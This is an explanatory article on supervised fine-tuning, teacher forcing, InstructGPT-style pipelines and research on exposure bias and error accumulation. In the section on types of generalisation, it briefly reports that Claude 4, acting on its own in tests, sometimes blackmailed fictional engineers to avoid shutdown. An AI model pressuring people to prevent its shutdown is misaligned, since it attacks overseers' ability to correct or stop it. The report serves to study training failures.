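# Supervised fine-tuning with teacher forcing, and how well it generalises to unseen tasks

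## What is supervised fine-tuning, and what comes after it?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a language model by example. Developers start with a model already trained on a very large body of general text. They give it prompts paired with the responses they want, and adjust it to make those responses more probable. During this training, the model predicts each next word of the response while seeing the correct text up to that point, a method called teacher forcing. SFT usually comes before any reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model produces its own responses and learns from a score. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, describes SFT as a widely used first stage of alignment training.

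Almost all developers of AI assistants rely on SFT, but its reputation is mixed. A common view is that a model trained this way does well on tasks close to its examples and badly on others. Lambert (2026) writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that, compared with SFT, RL from human feedback "generalizes far better across domains". Other researchers attribute much of the weakness to narrow data, short training or small models. Judging between these views requires knowing what a model can do before fine-tuning and what developers do to it afterwards.

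### Why a base model does not simply answer

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Beam, which the company Reflection describes in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), has a vocabulary of about 152,000 of them. Given some text, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write, it picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product, with one factor for each token given the tokens before it:

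$$P(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Pretraining adjusts the model so that real text gets a high probability by this measure, and the result is a base model. Reflection pretrained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens of web pages, code and scientific material.

A base model has learned to continue documents, and in many documents a question is not followed directly by its answer. Lambert writes that a base model given "What is the capital of France?" might go on to ask for the capital of Germany and then of Italy, as a quiz sheet would. In the OpenAI paper *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked the company's base model GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 produced three more story assignments, none of them about a frog. The researchers had chosen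 the prompt to illustrate this behaviour, but they had not chosen the output. GPT-3 could often do such tasks if the user worked on the prompt, for instance by putting a few solved examples before the request, so it partly had the ability, but a plain request did not reliably bring it out.

### Prompt-response pairs and who writes them

SFT trains the model to respond to requests, using pairs of prompts and responses. For example, the prompt might be "What is the capital of France?" and the response "The capital of France is Paris." Before training, software wraps each pair in a chat template, a set of special tokens that mark where the user's message starts and ends and where the assistant's begins. The model learns to answer after the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and to produce an end marker when it finishes. The objective is next-token prediction, as in pretraining.

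The response in such a pair is a demonstration written by a person, another model or the model being trained. Lambert recounts that soon after ChatGPT appeared in 2022, the best available datasets had about 10,000 human-written examples. Large synthetic datasets now work better on most tasks. He and his colleagues fine-tuned Tülu 3, an open model released in 2024, on about a million mostly synthetic examples, including text from stronger models such as GPT-4o.

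Reflection took most of its demonstrations for Beam's reasoning and tool use from an earlier version of the same model, which attempted tasks while filters removed wrong and poor attempts. Some lessons had to be taught with the model's own attempts. One was declining questions it could not answer, because a person writing "I don't know" would have had to guess what Beam knew. For this lesson, Reflection sampled an earlier version 16 times per question at each of six levels of reasoning effort. If the attempts contained only refusals and wrong answers, and most were refusals, the team kept a refusal as the demonstration. If they contained only refusals and right answers, and most were right, it kept a right answer.

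### InstructGPT: demonstrations, then a reward model, then RL

OpenAI set the pattern for later assistants in 2022 with InstructGPT, a fine-tuned GPT-3. Training had three stages.

The SFT stage used 12,725 training prompts. Contractors, about 40 across the whole project, wrote the demonstrations and 11,295 of the prompts. The other 1,430 prompts came from customers. The data was somewhat less varied than 12,725 unrelated prompts would be, because Ouyang and colleagues built several examples from a single instruction by attaching different sets of solved cases to it. They trained the model for 16 passes over the data. It began overfitting after one pass, as its predictions on held-back demonstrations got worse, but people still preferred the responses of models trained for more passes.

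The researchers next trained a reward model, a separate model that turns a prompt and a response into a single number. For its training data, contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. The difference between the numbers for two responses to the same prompt represents the log-odds that a person would prefer one to the other. The contractors agreed with each other's preferences about 73% of the time.

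In the RL stage, the language model is treated as a policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to responses given a prompt. A complete response sampled from the policy is called a rollout. The policy generated rollouts for about 31,000 new prompts, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted the policy to make high-scoring rollouts more likely. RL that uses a reward model trained on human feedback is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

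Responses sampled from the model being trained, such as InstructGPT's rollouts, are on-policy data, and responses from any other source, such as a contractor's demonstrations, are off-policy. Practice is looser than this definition. In Beam's RL run, the model kept being updated while slow rollouts were still in progress, so the sampled tokens came, on average, from a version of the model five updates old.

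Lambert gives an intuition for why RLHF might generalise better than SFT. SFT trains the model to imitate one specific response, token by token, in contexts close to the examples. RLHF uses feedback on the whole response, including which responses are worse, which a demonstration cannot show. This argument describes a mechanism and does not establish how large the difference is in any given experiment.

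Chasing a score has its own danger, because the reward model is only an approximation of what people want. Ouyang and colleagues therefore charged the policy a penalty for moving away from the SFT model. The measure behind the penalty is KL divergence, which says how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The order matters. Suppose P answers yes with probability 0.9 and no with probability 0.1, while Q gives each answer 0.5. With natural logarithms the divergence is about 0.37 from P to Q, and about 0.51 if the two change places. The average runs over what P produces, so the value is large when P often gives a response that Q makes very unlikely. In InstructGPT, P was the policy in training and Q the SFT model. With the penalty written out for a prompt *x* and a rollout *y*, the quantity to maximise was, on average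 over rollouts,

$$r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{RL}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)}$$

where *r* is the reward model's score and β sets the price of drifting. The final version also trained on some ordinary pretraining text, because RL alone had lowered scores on several public benchmarks.

The largest InstructGPT has 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), the same as GPT-3. Labellers preferred its responses 85% of the time, give or take 3 points, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had solved examples in its prompt. They even preferred the responses of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the full-sized GPT-3. These figures reflect the whole training pipeline, so they are a poor guide to the effect of SFT alone. When labellers compared the finished model with one that had been through SFT only, they chose the finished model about 73% of the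 time. The SFT-only model still ranked above GPT-3, with or without solved examples in GPT-3's prompt.

All this took far less computation than pretraining. SFT of the large model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second) and the RL version took 60, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) concluded from this small share that fine-tuning could teach little that was new, and mostly "unlocks" what GPT-3 could already do. Lambert holds a similar view of light fine-tuning, but expects that view to stop holding as developers devote more of their computation to the later stages.

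### What changed by 2026

Developers now spend much more on post-training, and most of the growth has gone into RL on checkable answers. A program tests whether the mathematical result is right or the code runs, so the task doesn't need a trained reward model. *ReTeach* (2026) calls this the default recipe for training language models after pretraining. Reflection, for example, filtered several million checkable tasks down to nearly a million and generated over 100 million rollouts in four weeks.

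SFT in that pipeline is short. It fixes the format of responses and tool calls, and it plants behaviours for RL to work on. The planting matters because RL can only reward what turns up in a rollout. Beam at first almost never declined a question, so Reflection put refusals into the SFT data and rewarded good ones afterwards. The company's engineers give a rule for what follows:

$$\frac{dL}{dt}\approx 2\kappa\eta\, g\,\pi(1-\pi)$$

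Here π is the share of rollouts that show a behaviour, *L* is the log-odds of that share, *g* is how much better the behaviour scores than the alternatives, and κη is a constant of the training recipe. A behaviour becomes more common if it scores above the alternatives, dies out if it scores below them, and stays about as common as SFT left it if it makes no difference to the score. A related equation for the reward itself, with its constant fitted on one run, predicted the gains in 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79. A test of a finished model therefore measures the combined effects of SFT and RL, and testing only the SFT checkpoint can mislead about what users will get.

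The demonstrations have also changed, and many now contain a chain of thought, the reasoning written out before the answer, which can run to thousands of tokens. According to *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), Mellum 2, a May 2026 model, had one SFT version with such reasoning and one without, both trained from the same checkpoint and data mix. Some models get their reasoning from SFT and have no RL stage of their own. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) gives the example of the smaller models derived from DeepSeek-R1, which learned by SFT from reasoning traces that the large model wrote. The order of stages also varies. According to Lambert, DeepSeek-R1 itself went through SFT, then RL, then SFT again on about 800,000 examples, and then more RL.

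A newer method, on-policy distillation, combines the two kinds of training. The model being trained writes the response, as in RL, and a teacher model supplies a target for every token. Reflection used this method to merge two separately trained versions of Beam, one for reasoning and tool use and one for safety and helpfulness.

Developers also train models on synthetic documents. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a model write texts that resemble pretraining material. Some discuss the company's written principles for Claude, and others are stories in which an AI behaves well. Anthropic then trains on these texts as it would on web pages, without user or assistant turns. The researchers use "SFT" only for training on chat transcripts.

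### Five meanings of "generalising"

Researchers call a test out-of-distribution (OOD) when it differs systematically from the training examples. It can differ in several ways, and a model may cope with one kind of difference but fail at another. The studies that disagree about whether SFT generalises badly test different kinds.

- New prompts of a known task. The model learned to summarise some articles and now gets others. InstructGPT's main result belongs here: the test prompts came from customers absent from the training data, who wanted broadly the same kinds of help. Only a handful of examples in other languages and in code went further.

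- A changed rule. The model learned a board game in which pieces move only forwards, and now the instructions let them move backwards. Much of what it learned still applies, but copying the old answers fails.

- A harder version. The model learned to multiply three-digit numbers and now gets six digits, or a problem that needs more steps than any in training. The rules are the same, with more room for a slip.

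- Another subject. The model trained on mathematics and now faces questions about law or chemistry. In Beam's RL run, the score on a web-browsing test rose from 50.1 to 57.9 over a stretch that contained no search or browsing tasks. That is a gain from RL, and browsing was not wholly new to the model either, since the earlier SFT data had covered every training domain, web search included.

- Another setting. The model learned in chat and now acts through tools over several steps, which is an agentic setting. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, Kutasov and colleagues report, the great majority of the data meant to make it helpful, honest and harmless was ordinary chat, with no tool use. That had been enough for models that people mostly talked to. In tests where Claude 4 could act on its own, it sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid a shutdown. The chat data came mostly from RLHF,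 so this kind of failure is not peculiar to SFT.

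## How does teacher forcing learn from a prompt-response pair?

Researchers test SFT on very different kinds of new task, but the training step barely changes across studies. To follow the arithmetic of that step, suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the demonstration is "It is Canberra".

### From a pair to a set of predictions

The software first puts the pair into a chat template. *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a chapter of Lambert's RLHF Book, describes the usual format. Each message has the role of system, user or assistant. An optional system message comes first and holds standing instructions such as today's date or a persona. User and assistant messages then alternate. A tokeniser cuts the formatted text into tokens and replaces each with its number in the vocabulary. To keep the example small, we treat each word of the response as one token, which gives four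 tokens including the end marker.

The model receives the prompt and correct response together as one sequence. It cannot copy the answer, because the calculation at each position uses only that position and earlier ones. At the word "is", the model predicts the next token from the prompt and "It is", without using the "Canberra" that follows. The target at each position is the next token in the sequence. Sebastian Raschka, who writes technical guides to language models, says this one-place shift is a common source of bugs. Many software libraries shift the targets automatically, and a programmer who shifts them again may lose the first response token from training.

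Each prediction starts as a list of scores called logits, one for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits *z* into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the model gives the four correct tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.95. At the second position, the contraction "'s" gets 0.45, slightly less than "is". At the third, "Sydney" gets 0.6, more than the correct "Canberra". With teacher forcing, the model still predicts the fourth token from "It is Canberra". The mistake adds to the loss at the third position, but "Sydney" never enters the input for a later one.

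During generation there is no correct text to supply, so the model continues from the tokens it has already produced. If the software always picks the most probable token, the model writes "It is Sydney" and then has to predict whether the response ends there, after a sentence that the training pair did not contain. If the software samples from the probabilities instead, the chance of reproducing the demonstration exactly is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.95, or about 9%.

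### Leaving the prompt out of the loss

Users supply the prompt, so the model doesn't need to learn to write it, and developers usually mask it. They replace the target at each prompt position with a dummy label (−100 in the PyTorch library), and the loss function skips those positions. The marker that opens the assistant's turn normally gets the dummy label too, because the application inserts it. The end marker keeps its real label because the model has to learn when to stop.

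Masking only removes the prompt's tokens from the loss, so the model isn't trained to predict them. In Raschka's example of a prompt with 1,000 tokens and a response with 50, about 95% of the terms in an unmasked loss would come from the prompt. With masking, the prompt stays in the input and the response still depends on it, so the model still has to process it. Training even changes how the model processes prompts, because the gradient from the response flows back through the model's internal states at the prompt positions.

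Which tokens to mask from the loss depends on what the model should produce. In a conversation with several turns, developers may train on every assistant message, or only on the last and use the earlier ones as context. For a model that uses tools, they train on its tool calls but mask the results, because those come from the environment. A model meant to write both sides of a dialogue needs no prompt mask.

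### The loss, worked through

The SFT loss for one pair is the sum of the negative log probabilities of the correct tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* the demonstration and θ the model's weights, another name for its parameters. For the example, with natural logarithms:

| Correct token | Text the model is conditioned on | Probability | Loss | Gradient on the token's logit |
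|---|---|---|---|---|
| It | prompt | 0.90 | 0.105 | −0.10 |
| is | prompt, It | 0.50 | 0.693 | −0.50 |
| Canberra | prompt, It is | 0.20 | 1.609 | −0.80 |
| end marker | prompt, It is Canberra | 0.95 | 0.051 | −0.05 |

The total is about 2.46. Adding the logs of probabilities gives the log of their product, so 2.46 is also the negative log of the 9% chance of sampling the whole demonstration. Lowering the loss is therefore equivalent to making the demonstration more probable.

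Training software usually reports the average loss per token, which is 0.61 here. A chapter from a book on post-training, No Starch Press' *Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), shows how to convert such losses to probabilities. A loss of 2.3 corresponds to a probability of about 0.1 for the correct token, and a loss of 1.8 to about 0.165. The average loss of 0.61 corresponds to 0.54, which is the geometric mean of the probabilities assigned to the correct tokens.

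If the loss is averaged with equal weight on every token in a batch, long responses influence it more than short ones. A chain of thought with 4,000 tokens counts a thousand times as much as the four-token reply about Canberra. Some implementations give each example equal weight instead.

### The gradient

The last column of the table gives the gradient, which is how fast the loss changes as a logit changes. It follows from the loss at a single position, written in terms of the logits:

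$$\ell_t=-z_{y_t}+\log\sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The derivative of the second term with respect to any logit is that token's probability. The first term contributes −1 for the correct token and nothing for the others. So

$$\frac{\partial \ell_t}{\partial z_k}=p_k-\mathbf{1}[k=y_t]$$

where the last symbol equals 1 if *k* is the correct token and 0 otherwise. For the correct token, the gradient is its predicted probability minus one.

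Training moves against the gradient, which pushes the correct token's logit up with a strength of one minus its probability, and every other logit down with a strength equal to that token's probability. The upward push on "Canberra" is 0.8, more than half of the total of 1.45 for the four correct tokens. The push on the end marker, which the model already predicts well, is 0.05. At the third position, the downward push on "Sydney" is 0.6.

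Suppose "Melbourne" has the remaining 0.2 probability at this position and training could shift the three logits directly by these amounts. The probability of "Canberra" would then rise from 0.2 to 0.47, and that of "Sydney" would fall from 0.6 to 0.35.

Training cannot set logits one by one, because the model computes them from weights that it uses for every token of every text. Backpropagation works out how much each weight contributed to the loss, and the optimiser changes all the weights slightly. A change that makes "Canberra" more likely therefore also alters the model's predictions for other prompts. This is the only way SFT can improve or worsen performance on tasks outside its examples.

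### The size of an update

The usual optimiser, AdamW, sets the step for each weight separately, with smaller steps for weights that have a history of large gradients. It also shrinks all weights slightly towards zero. The learning rate sets the overall size of the steps, and developers keep it low in SFT because the model already works. OLMo 2, an open model that the RLHF Book uses as an example, had a peak learning rate of 3 × 10<sup>−4</sup> in pretraining and 1 × 10<sup>−5</sup> in SFT, thirty times lower. Its successor, Olmo 3, used between 5 × 10<sup>−5</sup> and 8 × 10<sup>−5</sup> in SFT, partly because its software packed several examples into each training sequence, which averaged the gradient over more useful tokens.

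A few hundred such updates can visibly change a model's behaviour. In one of the book's exercises, readers fine-tune a small OLMo 2 base model on human-written demonstrations and print its replies every 50 updates. At the start, the model rambles, repeats the prompt and produces malformed role markers. After a few hundred updates, it gives short answers and stops.

Fine-tuning can appear to change a model's internals a little or a lot, depending on the measure. Chopra fine-tuned separate copies of Gemma 3 1B, a small instruction-tuned Google model, on four tasks. The directions of the model's internal activations hardly changed, with cosine similarity to the originals staying at 0.96 or above, where 1 means the same direction. Chopra then used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The similarity of these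 features fell as low as 0.557 in a late layer. Google had trained the autoencoder on the model before this fine-tuning, so part of the drop may reflect a poorer fit to the changed model.

### Why developers train on the correct text

The term "teacher forcing" comes from research on recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time and feed information from each step into the next. It is usually traced to Williams and Zipser (1989), who described replacing a unit's actual output with the desired output, or "teacher signal", in later computation in *A Learning Algorithm for Continually Running Fully Recurrent Neural Networks*. "We call this technique teacher forcing," they wrote, as quoted in Machine Learning Mastery's tutorial *What is Teacher Forcing for Recurrent Neural Networks?* They called the technique "frequently used" and did not claim to have invented it. Pearlmutter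 had used the term slightly earlier in *Learning State Space Trajectories in Recurrent Neural Networks*, a report dated 31 December 1988, where he listed teacher forcing among the elaborations of his method. By the time of *Professor Forcing* (2016), researchers on recurrent networks used the term for ordinary maximum-likelihood training, which adjusts a model to make the observed data as probable as possible.

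One early reason for using teacher forcing was that it made training more stable. A Machine Learning Mastery tutorial gives the example of a network learning a sentence that begins with "Mary". The untrained network predicts "a" instead. If "a" then becomes its input, every later prediction starts from the wrong text, and the network is penalised at each step for a single mistake, which makes learning slow and erratic. Teacher forcing uses "Mary" as the next input, so the network is penalised for that mistake only at the first word. This is like an examiner giving a student the right answer to part one of a calculation before the student starts part two.

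Teacher forcing also speeds up training for modern language models. Because the correct text is known in advance, a model can compute its predictions for all positions in parallel. A response of 4,000 tokens needs one pass through the model in training, while generating it takes about 4,000 passes in sequence. *Parallel Scheduled Sampling* (2019) describes how an older method, scheduled sampling, loses this speed advantage. The method randomly replaces some of the correct input tokens with the model's predictions, and in its original form it has to work through the text in order.

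Teacher forcing also needs no reward, so nobody has to build a reward model or a program that checks answers. Someone still has to supply a good response, but the model does not have to find it itself. SFT raises the probability of "It is Canberra" even if the model would almost never have produced it.

Finally, teacher forcing provides a training signal at every token. RL with a single score for the whole response gives the model roughly the same small amount of information however long the response is, whereas the information from a teacher's judgement on each token grows with the response's length. *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites this estimate, then presents experiments that cast doubt on how much the extra signal helps.

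### Matching a distribution

So far the demonstration has been a single fixed text. In a large dataset it is better to think of demonstrations as samples from a distribution, since different writers answer the same question differently. Call the probability of a response under that distribution *q*. The KL divergence from the data to the model is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p_\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}[\log q(y\mid x)]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}[\log p_\theta(y\mid x)]$$

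where 𝔼 stands for the average over responses drawn from *q*. The first term depends only on the data, so training cannot change it. The second, with its minus sign, is the average SFT loss. The two quantities differ by a constant, and whatever lowers one lowers the other by the same amount. Lambert, in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, a 2026 lecture, gives this derivation and calls the direction "forward KL". RL with a KL penalty minimises a divergence in the opposite order, averaged over the model's own responses.

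The loss is an average over the writers' responses, so it becomes very large if the model gives any of them almost no probability. The model therefore has to spread its probability over everything the writers do. If half of them write "It is" and half write "It's", the lowest possible average loss at that position is 0.693, which the model reaches by giving each form a probability of 0.5. The 0.693 in the worked example may therefore not reflect any error by the model.

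Real datasets, however, often contain only one response to each prompt. A model then minimises the loss on those samples by giving every demonstration a probability of 1, which amounts to memorising the dataset. The derivation shows what the loss rewards on the training prompts. The model's behaviour on other prompts depends on what it learned in pretraining, how varied the data is and when training stops, none of which the formula includes.

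### Cloning behaviour and distilling a teacher

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, show that teacher forcing is the same procedure as behaviour cloning, which researchers in robotics and control named before language models used it. In behaviour cloning, a system learns to act by predicting an expert's recorded actions. In teacher forcing, the state is the text so far, the action is to append the next token, and the expert is whoever or whatever produced the data. Behaviour cloning treats each recorded state and action as an independent example, so learning to make a sequence of decisions becomes ordinary classification. For a language model, the classes are the tokens in its vocabulary.

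The proof depends on a suitable choice of error measure. At each step, Arora and colleagues take the log of the ratio of the expert's probability for the next token to the model's, averaged over the expert's choices. A model that imitates the expert perfectly has zero error. The resulting loss differs from the teacher-forcing loss by a constant, so minimising either gives the same model. Both losses are averaged over states that the expert reached. In use, however, the model reaches states through its own choices, and users care about its performance there.

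If the demonstrations come from another model, SFT is also a form of distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher. Liu and colleagues start from full distillation, where the teacher generates a response and the student is trained to match the teacher's probabilities for the entire vocabulary at every position, again by minimising a forward KL divergence. They then keep only the token the teacher generated and use its log probability in place of the full comparison. Dropping a term that does not depend on the student leaves the SFT loss, so they describe SFT as off-policy distillation with sampled tokens.

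Full distillation and SFT have the same target on average, but a single SFT example carries less information. Suppose a teacher gives "is" and "'s" equal probability. Full distillation gives the student both probabilities at once, while SFT gives it only the form the teacher happened to write, so the student needs many examples to learn the even split. The advantage of SFT is that it requires only text, so it works even when the teacher's probabilities are unavailable, as with a human teacher.

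### What the loss leaves out

The loss does not account for whether another answer would have been just as good. In the example, "It's Canberra" is a correct reply, yet a gradient of 0.45 lowers the logit of "'s", just as a gradient of 0.6 lowers the logit of the factual error "Sydney". The loss treats both alike because the demonstration contains neither token. Other demonstrations that use the contraction can raise its logit again, but only if the dataset includes them. This gap between loss and quality may also explain why people preferred InstructGPT's SFT models after the extra passes that caused overfitting. A held-out demonstration is one of many acceptable responses, so a model can predict it less well without giving worse answers.

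The loss also doesn't measure which tokens matter. "Canberra" gets a large gradient because the model assigned the word a low probability, and a misspelling or an arbitrary name with the same probability would get an equally large one. Shen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority*, argue that equal weighting lets common, easy tokens dominate training, while the rare tokens that decide whether reasoning is correct learn too little. They say the average gradient is much larger for easy tokens than for hard ones, which is difficult to reconcile with the formula above, since a token that the model already predicts well produces almost no gradient. However, easy tokens can still contribute a lot to the total gradient because they make up most text. Sixteen tokens with a probability of 0.95 together contribute as much as one with a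 probability of 0.2.

Experiments by Liu and colleagues give better evidence that tokens matter unequally. They trained Qwen3 models on mathematics with on-policy distillation, using nine combinations of teacher and student. They then kept the teacher's signal only for the one or two tokens in each response on which teacher and student disagreed most, about 0.05% of all tokens. In most cases the students did at least as well as with the full signal. Even one token picked at random improved their reasoning. However, the students had written the training responses themselves, so the result does not show that SFT could discard most of a demonstration in the same way.

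The loss also doesn't measure what the model would do after a mistake. Shen and colleagues point out that the next input contains the correct token, however wrong the prediction was. According to No Starch Press, the model is therefore not trained to recover from its own errors, which may accumulate over a long response. Suppose two models assign identical probabilities to every token of "It is Canberra", but after writing "Sydney" by mistake, one would correct itself and the other would go on to describe the harbour. They would still have the same loss on this pair and the same gradients on their logits.

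## Does training on correct text leave a model unable to recover from its own errors?

Teacher forcing trains a model on correct prefixes (the text so far), but in use the model continues from prefixes it wrote itself, such as the mistaken "It is Sydney". Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. The concern is that one mistake makes the prefix unfamiliar, which makes another mistake more likely, so the text moves further from correct text with every step. Shen and colleagues state the strongest form of this concern, that under ordinary SFT "the model never learns to recover from failure", but they argue for it without testing it.

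### How the cost can grow with the square of length

The classic argument comes from imitation learning, the study of systems that learn from an expert's behaviour. Ross and Bagnell made it in 2010, and Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, restate it in a few lines. Suppose a model that has made no mistake so far departs from the expert with probability ε at each step. Its first mistake then comes at step *t* with probability ε(1−ε)<sup>*t*−1</sup>. If it never gets back on course, it loses that step and all the later ones, which is *H* − *t* + 1 steps in a response of length *H*. The average loss is

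$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}(H-t+1)=H-\frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon}\left[1-(1-\epsilon)^H\right]$$

which is never more than εH². A model that recovers at once loses only the mistaken steps, or εH on average. With an error rate of 0.001 per token, the average number of tokens lost is:

| Length of response | Model never recovers | Model recovers after 20 tokens | Model recovers at once |
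|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.9 | 1.8 | 0.1 |
| 200 | 18.8 | 3.7 | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 368 | 19 | 1 |
| 2,000 | 1,136 | 39 | 2 |

When the response length increases from 100 to 200 tokens, the loss nearly quadruples for the model that never recovers and roughly doubles for the other two. The loss grows more slowly at greater lengths because it cannot exceed the whole response.

All three models have the same error rate, and each has a 63% chance of making at least one mistake in 1,000 tokens. The gap between 368 tokens and 1 comes entirely from the assumption that a single mistake ruins everything after it. The training loss cannot show whether that assumption holds.

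Critics of language models often use a simpler calculation. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) point out in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that with an error rate of 1% per token, a response of 200 tokens has about an 86% chance of containing an error. This is the chance that the response departs from one reference text, but a response that departs from it, such as "It's Canberra", can still be good.

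Rajaraman and colleagues also proved that quadratic growth in error is unavoidable in the worst case, even for a learner that can ask the expert questions during training. In their proof, the learner reaches situations that it never met in training and has no information about what the expert would do there. The proof treats each situation separately, so training on one does not help in another. A language model uses the same weights for every prefix, so it may be able to continue correctly from a text it has never seen, but how well it does so has to be measured by experiment.

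### Measurements of drift and recovery

Arora and colleagues had the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, continue 20,000 Wikipedia passages from 50-token prompts, for at most 512 tokens each. A second GPT-2, fine-tuned on Wikipedia, served as the expert, and the researchers compared the two models' probabilities over the course of each continuation. The accumulated error grew almost quadratically with the length of the continuation.

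They also calculated how much of the error was excess, meaning error the model would not have made if the expert had written every prefix. The excess was 39% when the model sampled from its probabilities and 61% when it always took the most probable token. It reached 70% with beam search, which tracks several candidate texts and keeps the most probable. It fell to 25% when the model sampled from somewhat flattened probabilities, which made less likely tokens come up more often. The methods with the most excess error also produced the most repetitive text. In one example, the model repeated the same sentence about a naval blockade over and over when it always took the most probable token.

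Perplexity, the usual test score for language models, doesn't measure this drift because it is calculated from the average loss per token on real text, where the model always predicts from a correct prefix. In the GPT-2 experiment, the logarithm of perplexity had a correlation of 0.9997 with the error on the expert's prefixes, but only 0.40 with the error on the model's own prefixes.

The experiment shows that errors accumulate, but GPT-2 was far from the worst case. An excess of 39% means its error was 1.39 times that of a model with no accumulation, while the theoretical upper limit for a text of 400 tokens is 400 times. The measurement also relied on an imperfect expert, a network trained on ordinary articles, so some of the error measured on strange or repetitive text may be the expert's own. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment*, a 2026 study of distillation in models that handle images as well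 as text, used the same measure and reported that exposure bias persisted.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery*. They trained a 16-layer transformer on Wikipedia text and had it continue prefixes of real text and prefixes it had written itself. If exposure bias were serious, the continuations of real text should have been much better. On automatic measures of quality and diversity, the difference was about 1%. On a measure that compared next-word probabilities directly, it was mostly 1% to 2% and did not grow much as the prefix went from 20 to 100 words.

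Human judges gave similar results. On a scale from 0 to 5, they rated the quality of continuations at 3.61 after 60 words of real text and 3.59 after 60 words of the model's own. They rated how well the continuations fitted their context at 3.93 and 3.80 respectively, but text written by the model is a worse context to fit.

Tianxing He and colleagues then replaced 30% of the words in the prefixes with random ones. This lowered the quality of the text that followed by around 10%, so the model was sensitive to bad input. But the effect shrank when they let the model write for a while before scoring its text. They call this self-recovery and suggest that it counteracts exposure bias.

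The two studies partly measured different things. Arora and colleagues used the logarithm of a probability ratio, which can become very large when the model gives very little probability to a token the expert favours. He and colleagues used measures with a fixed maximum, so a few very bad steps count for less. In He and colleagues' study, the trained model and the stand-in for the true distribution were also trained on closely matching text, whereas Arora and colleagues compared a general GPT-2 with one specialised in Wikipedia.

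Both studies used small models and open-ended prose, where a text can change direction and still be acceptable. An early wrong number in a calculation is more serious, because fluent sentences after it do not correct the answer. He and colleagues accept that exposure bias could be more serious in other applications. They also note that a model that ignored context would pass their test, since its own mistakes could not affect it.

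Researchers have proposed remedies that use model-generated text, including scheduled sampling, DAgger and energy-based fine-tuning, but exposing a model to errors does not always help. *S²LMR* (2026) describes a system that searches a long document in several steps, each depending on the passages it has already picked. Training the system on its own imperfect picks gave nearly the same accuracy as teacher forcing on documents of the training length, but on longer documents accuracy fell faster than with teacher forcing.

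### Why a better fit means less drift

Schmidt (2019) argues in *Generalization in Generation* that the debate over exposure bias is misdirected, and that the problem is a failure to generalise, judged by some standard of quality that likelihood does not capture. Teacher forcing follows directly from maximum-likelihood training of a model that predicts one token at a time. With enough capacity, such a model could in principle learn the data's distribution exactly. The prefixes it generated would then be of the same kind as those it was trained on, so there would be no mismatch between them. He thinks many proposed remedies work because they stop the model fitting its training texts too closely.

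The argument is sound for an ideal model, but it does not establish how quickly a real, imperfect model drifts. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) address that question in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* for behaviour cloning with log loss, the loss used in SFT. They find that the gap between the imitator's performance and the expert's need not grow with sequence length.

In the simplest case, the expert always gives the same response to a given prompt. The SFT loss on a response is then the negative log of the probability that the model reproduces all of it. If that probability is 1 − δ, the model departs from the expert in a fraction δ of its responses. Suppose a response earns a total reward between 0 and *R*. Even if every departure reduces the reward to 0, the model's average reward is at most δ*R* below the expert's, whether the response has 100 tokens or 10,000.

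Foster and colleagues show that the loss in reward shrinks as the number of demonstrations *n* grows, without any further dependence on length:

$$J(\pi^\star)-J(\hat\pi)\lesssim\frac{R\,\log|\Pi|}{n}$$

Here *J* is the average total reward, π* the expert, π̂ the trained model and Π the set of policies the model could have learned. The sign ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor". Earlier analyses had an extra factor of *H*. They assumed, as the table above does, that the error per step stays the same as responses get longer. But a longer demonstration also contains more tokens to learn from, so the error per token can be lower.

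The result has several conditions:

- The set Π must contain the expert's policy, so the model has to be capable of imitating the expert exactly.
- The total reward must have a fixed maximum. If each step can earn its own point, *R* equals *H* and the cost grows in proportion to length.
- The model must use the same parameters at every step, as language models do. With separate parameters for each step, the extra factor of *H* returns.
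- With an expert that varies its responses, as human writers do, the cost can again grow with the square of length when each step earns its own reward. It grows only in proportion to length if mistakes are cheap enough to recover from.

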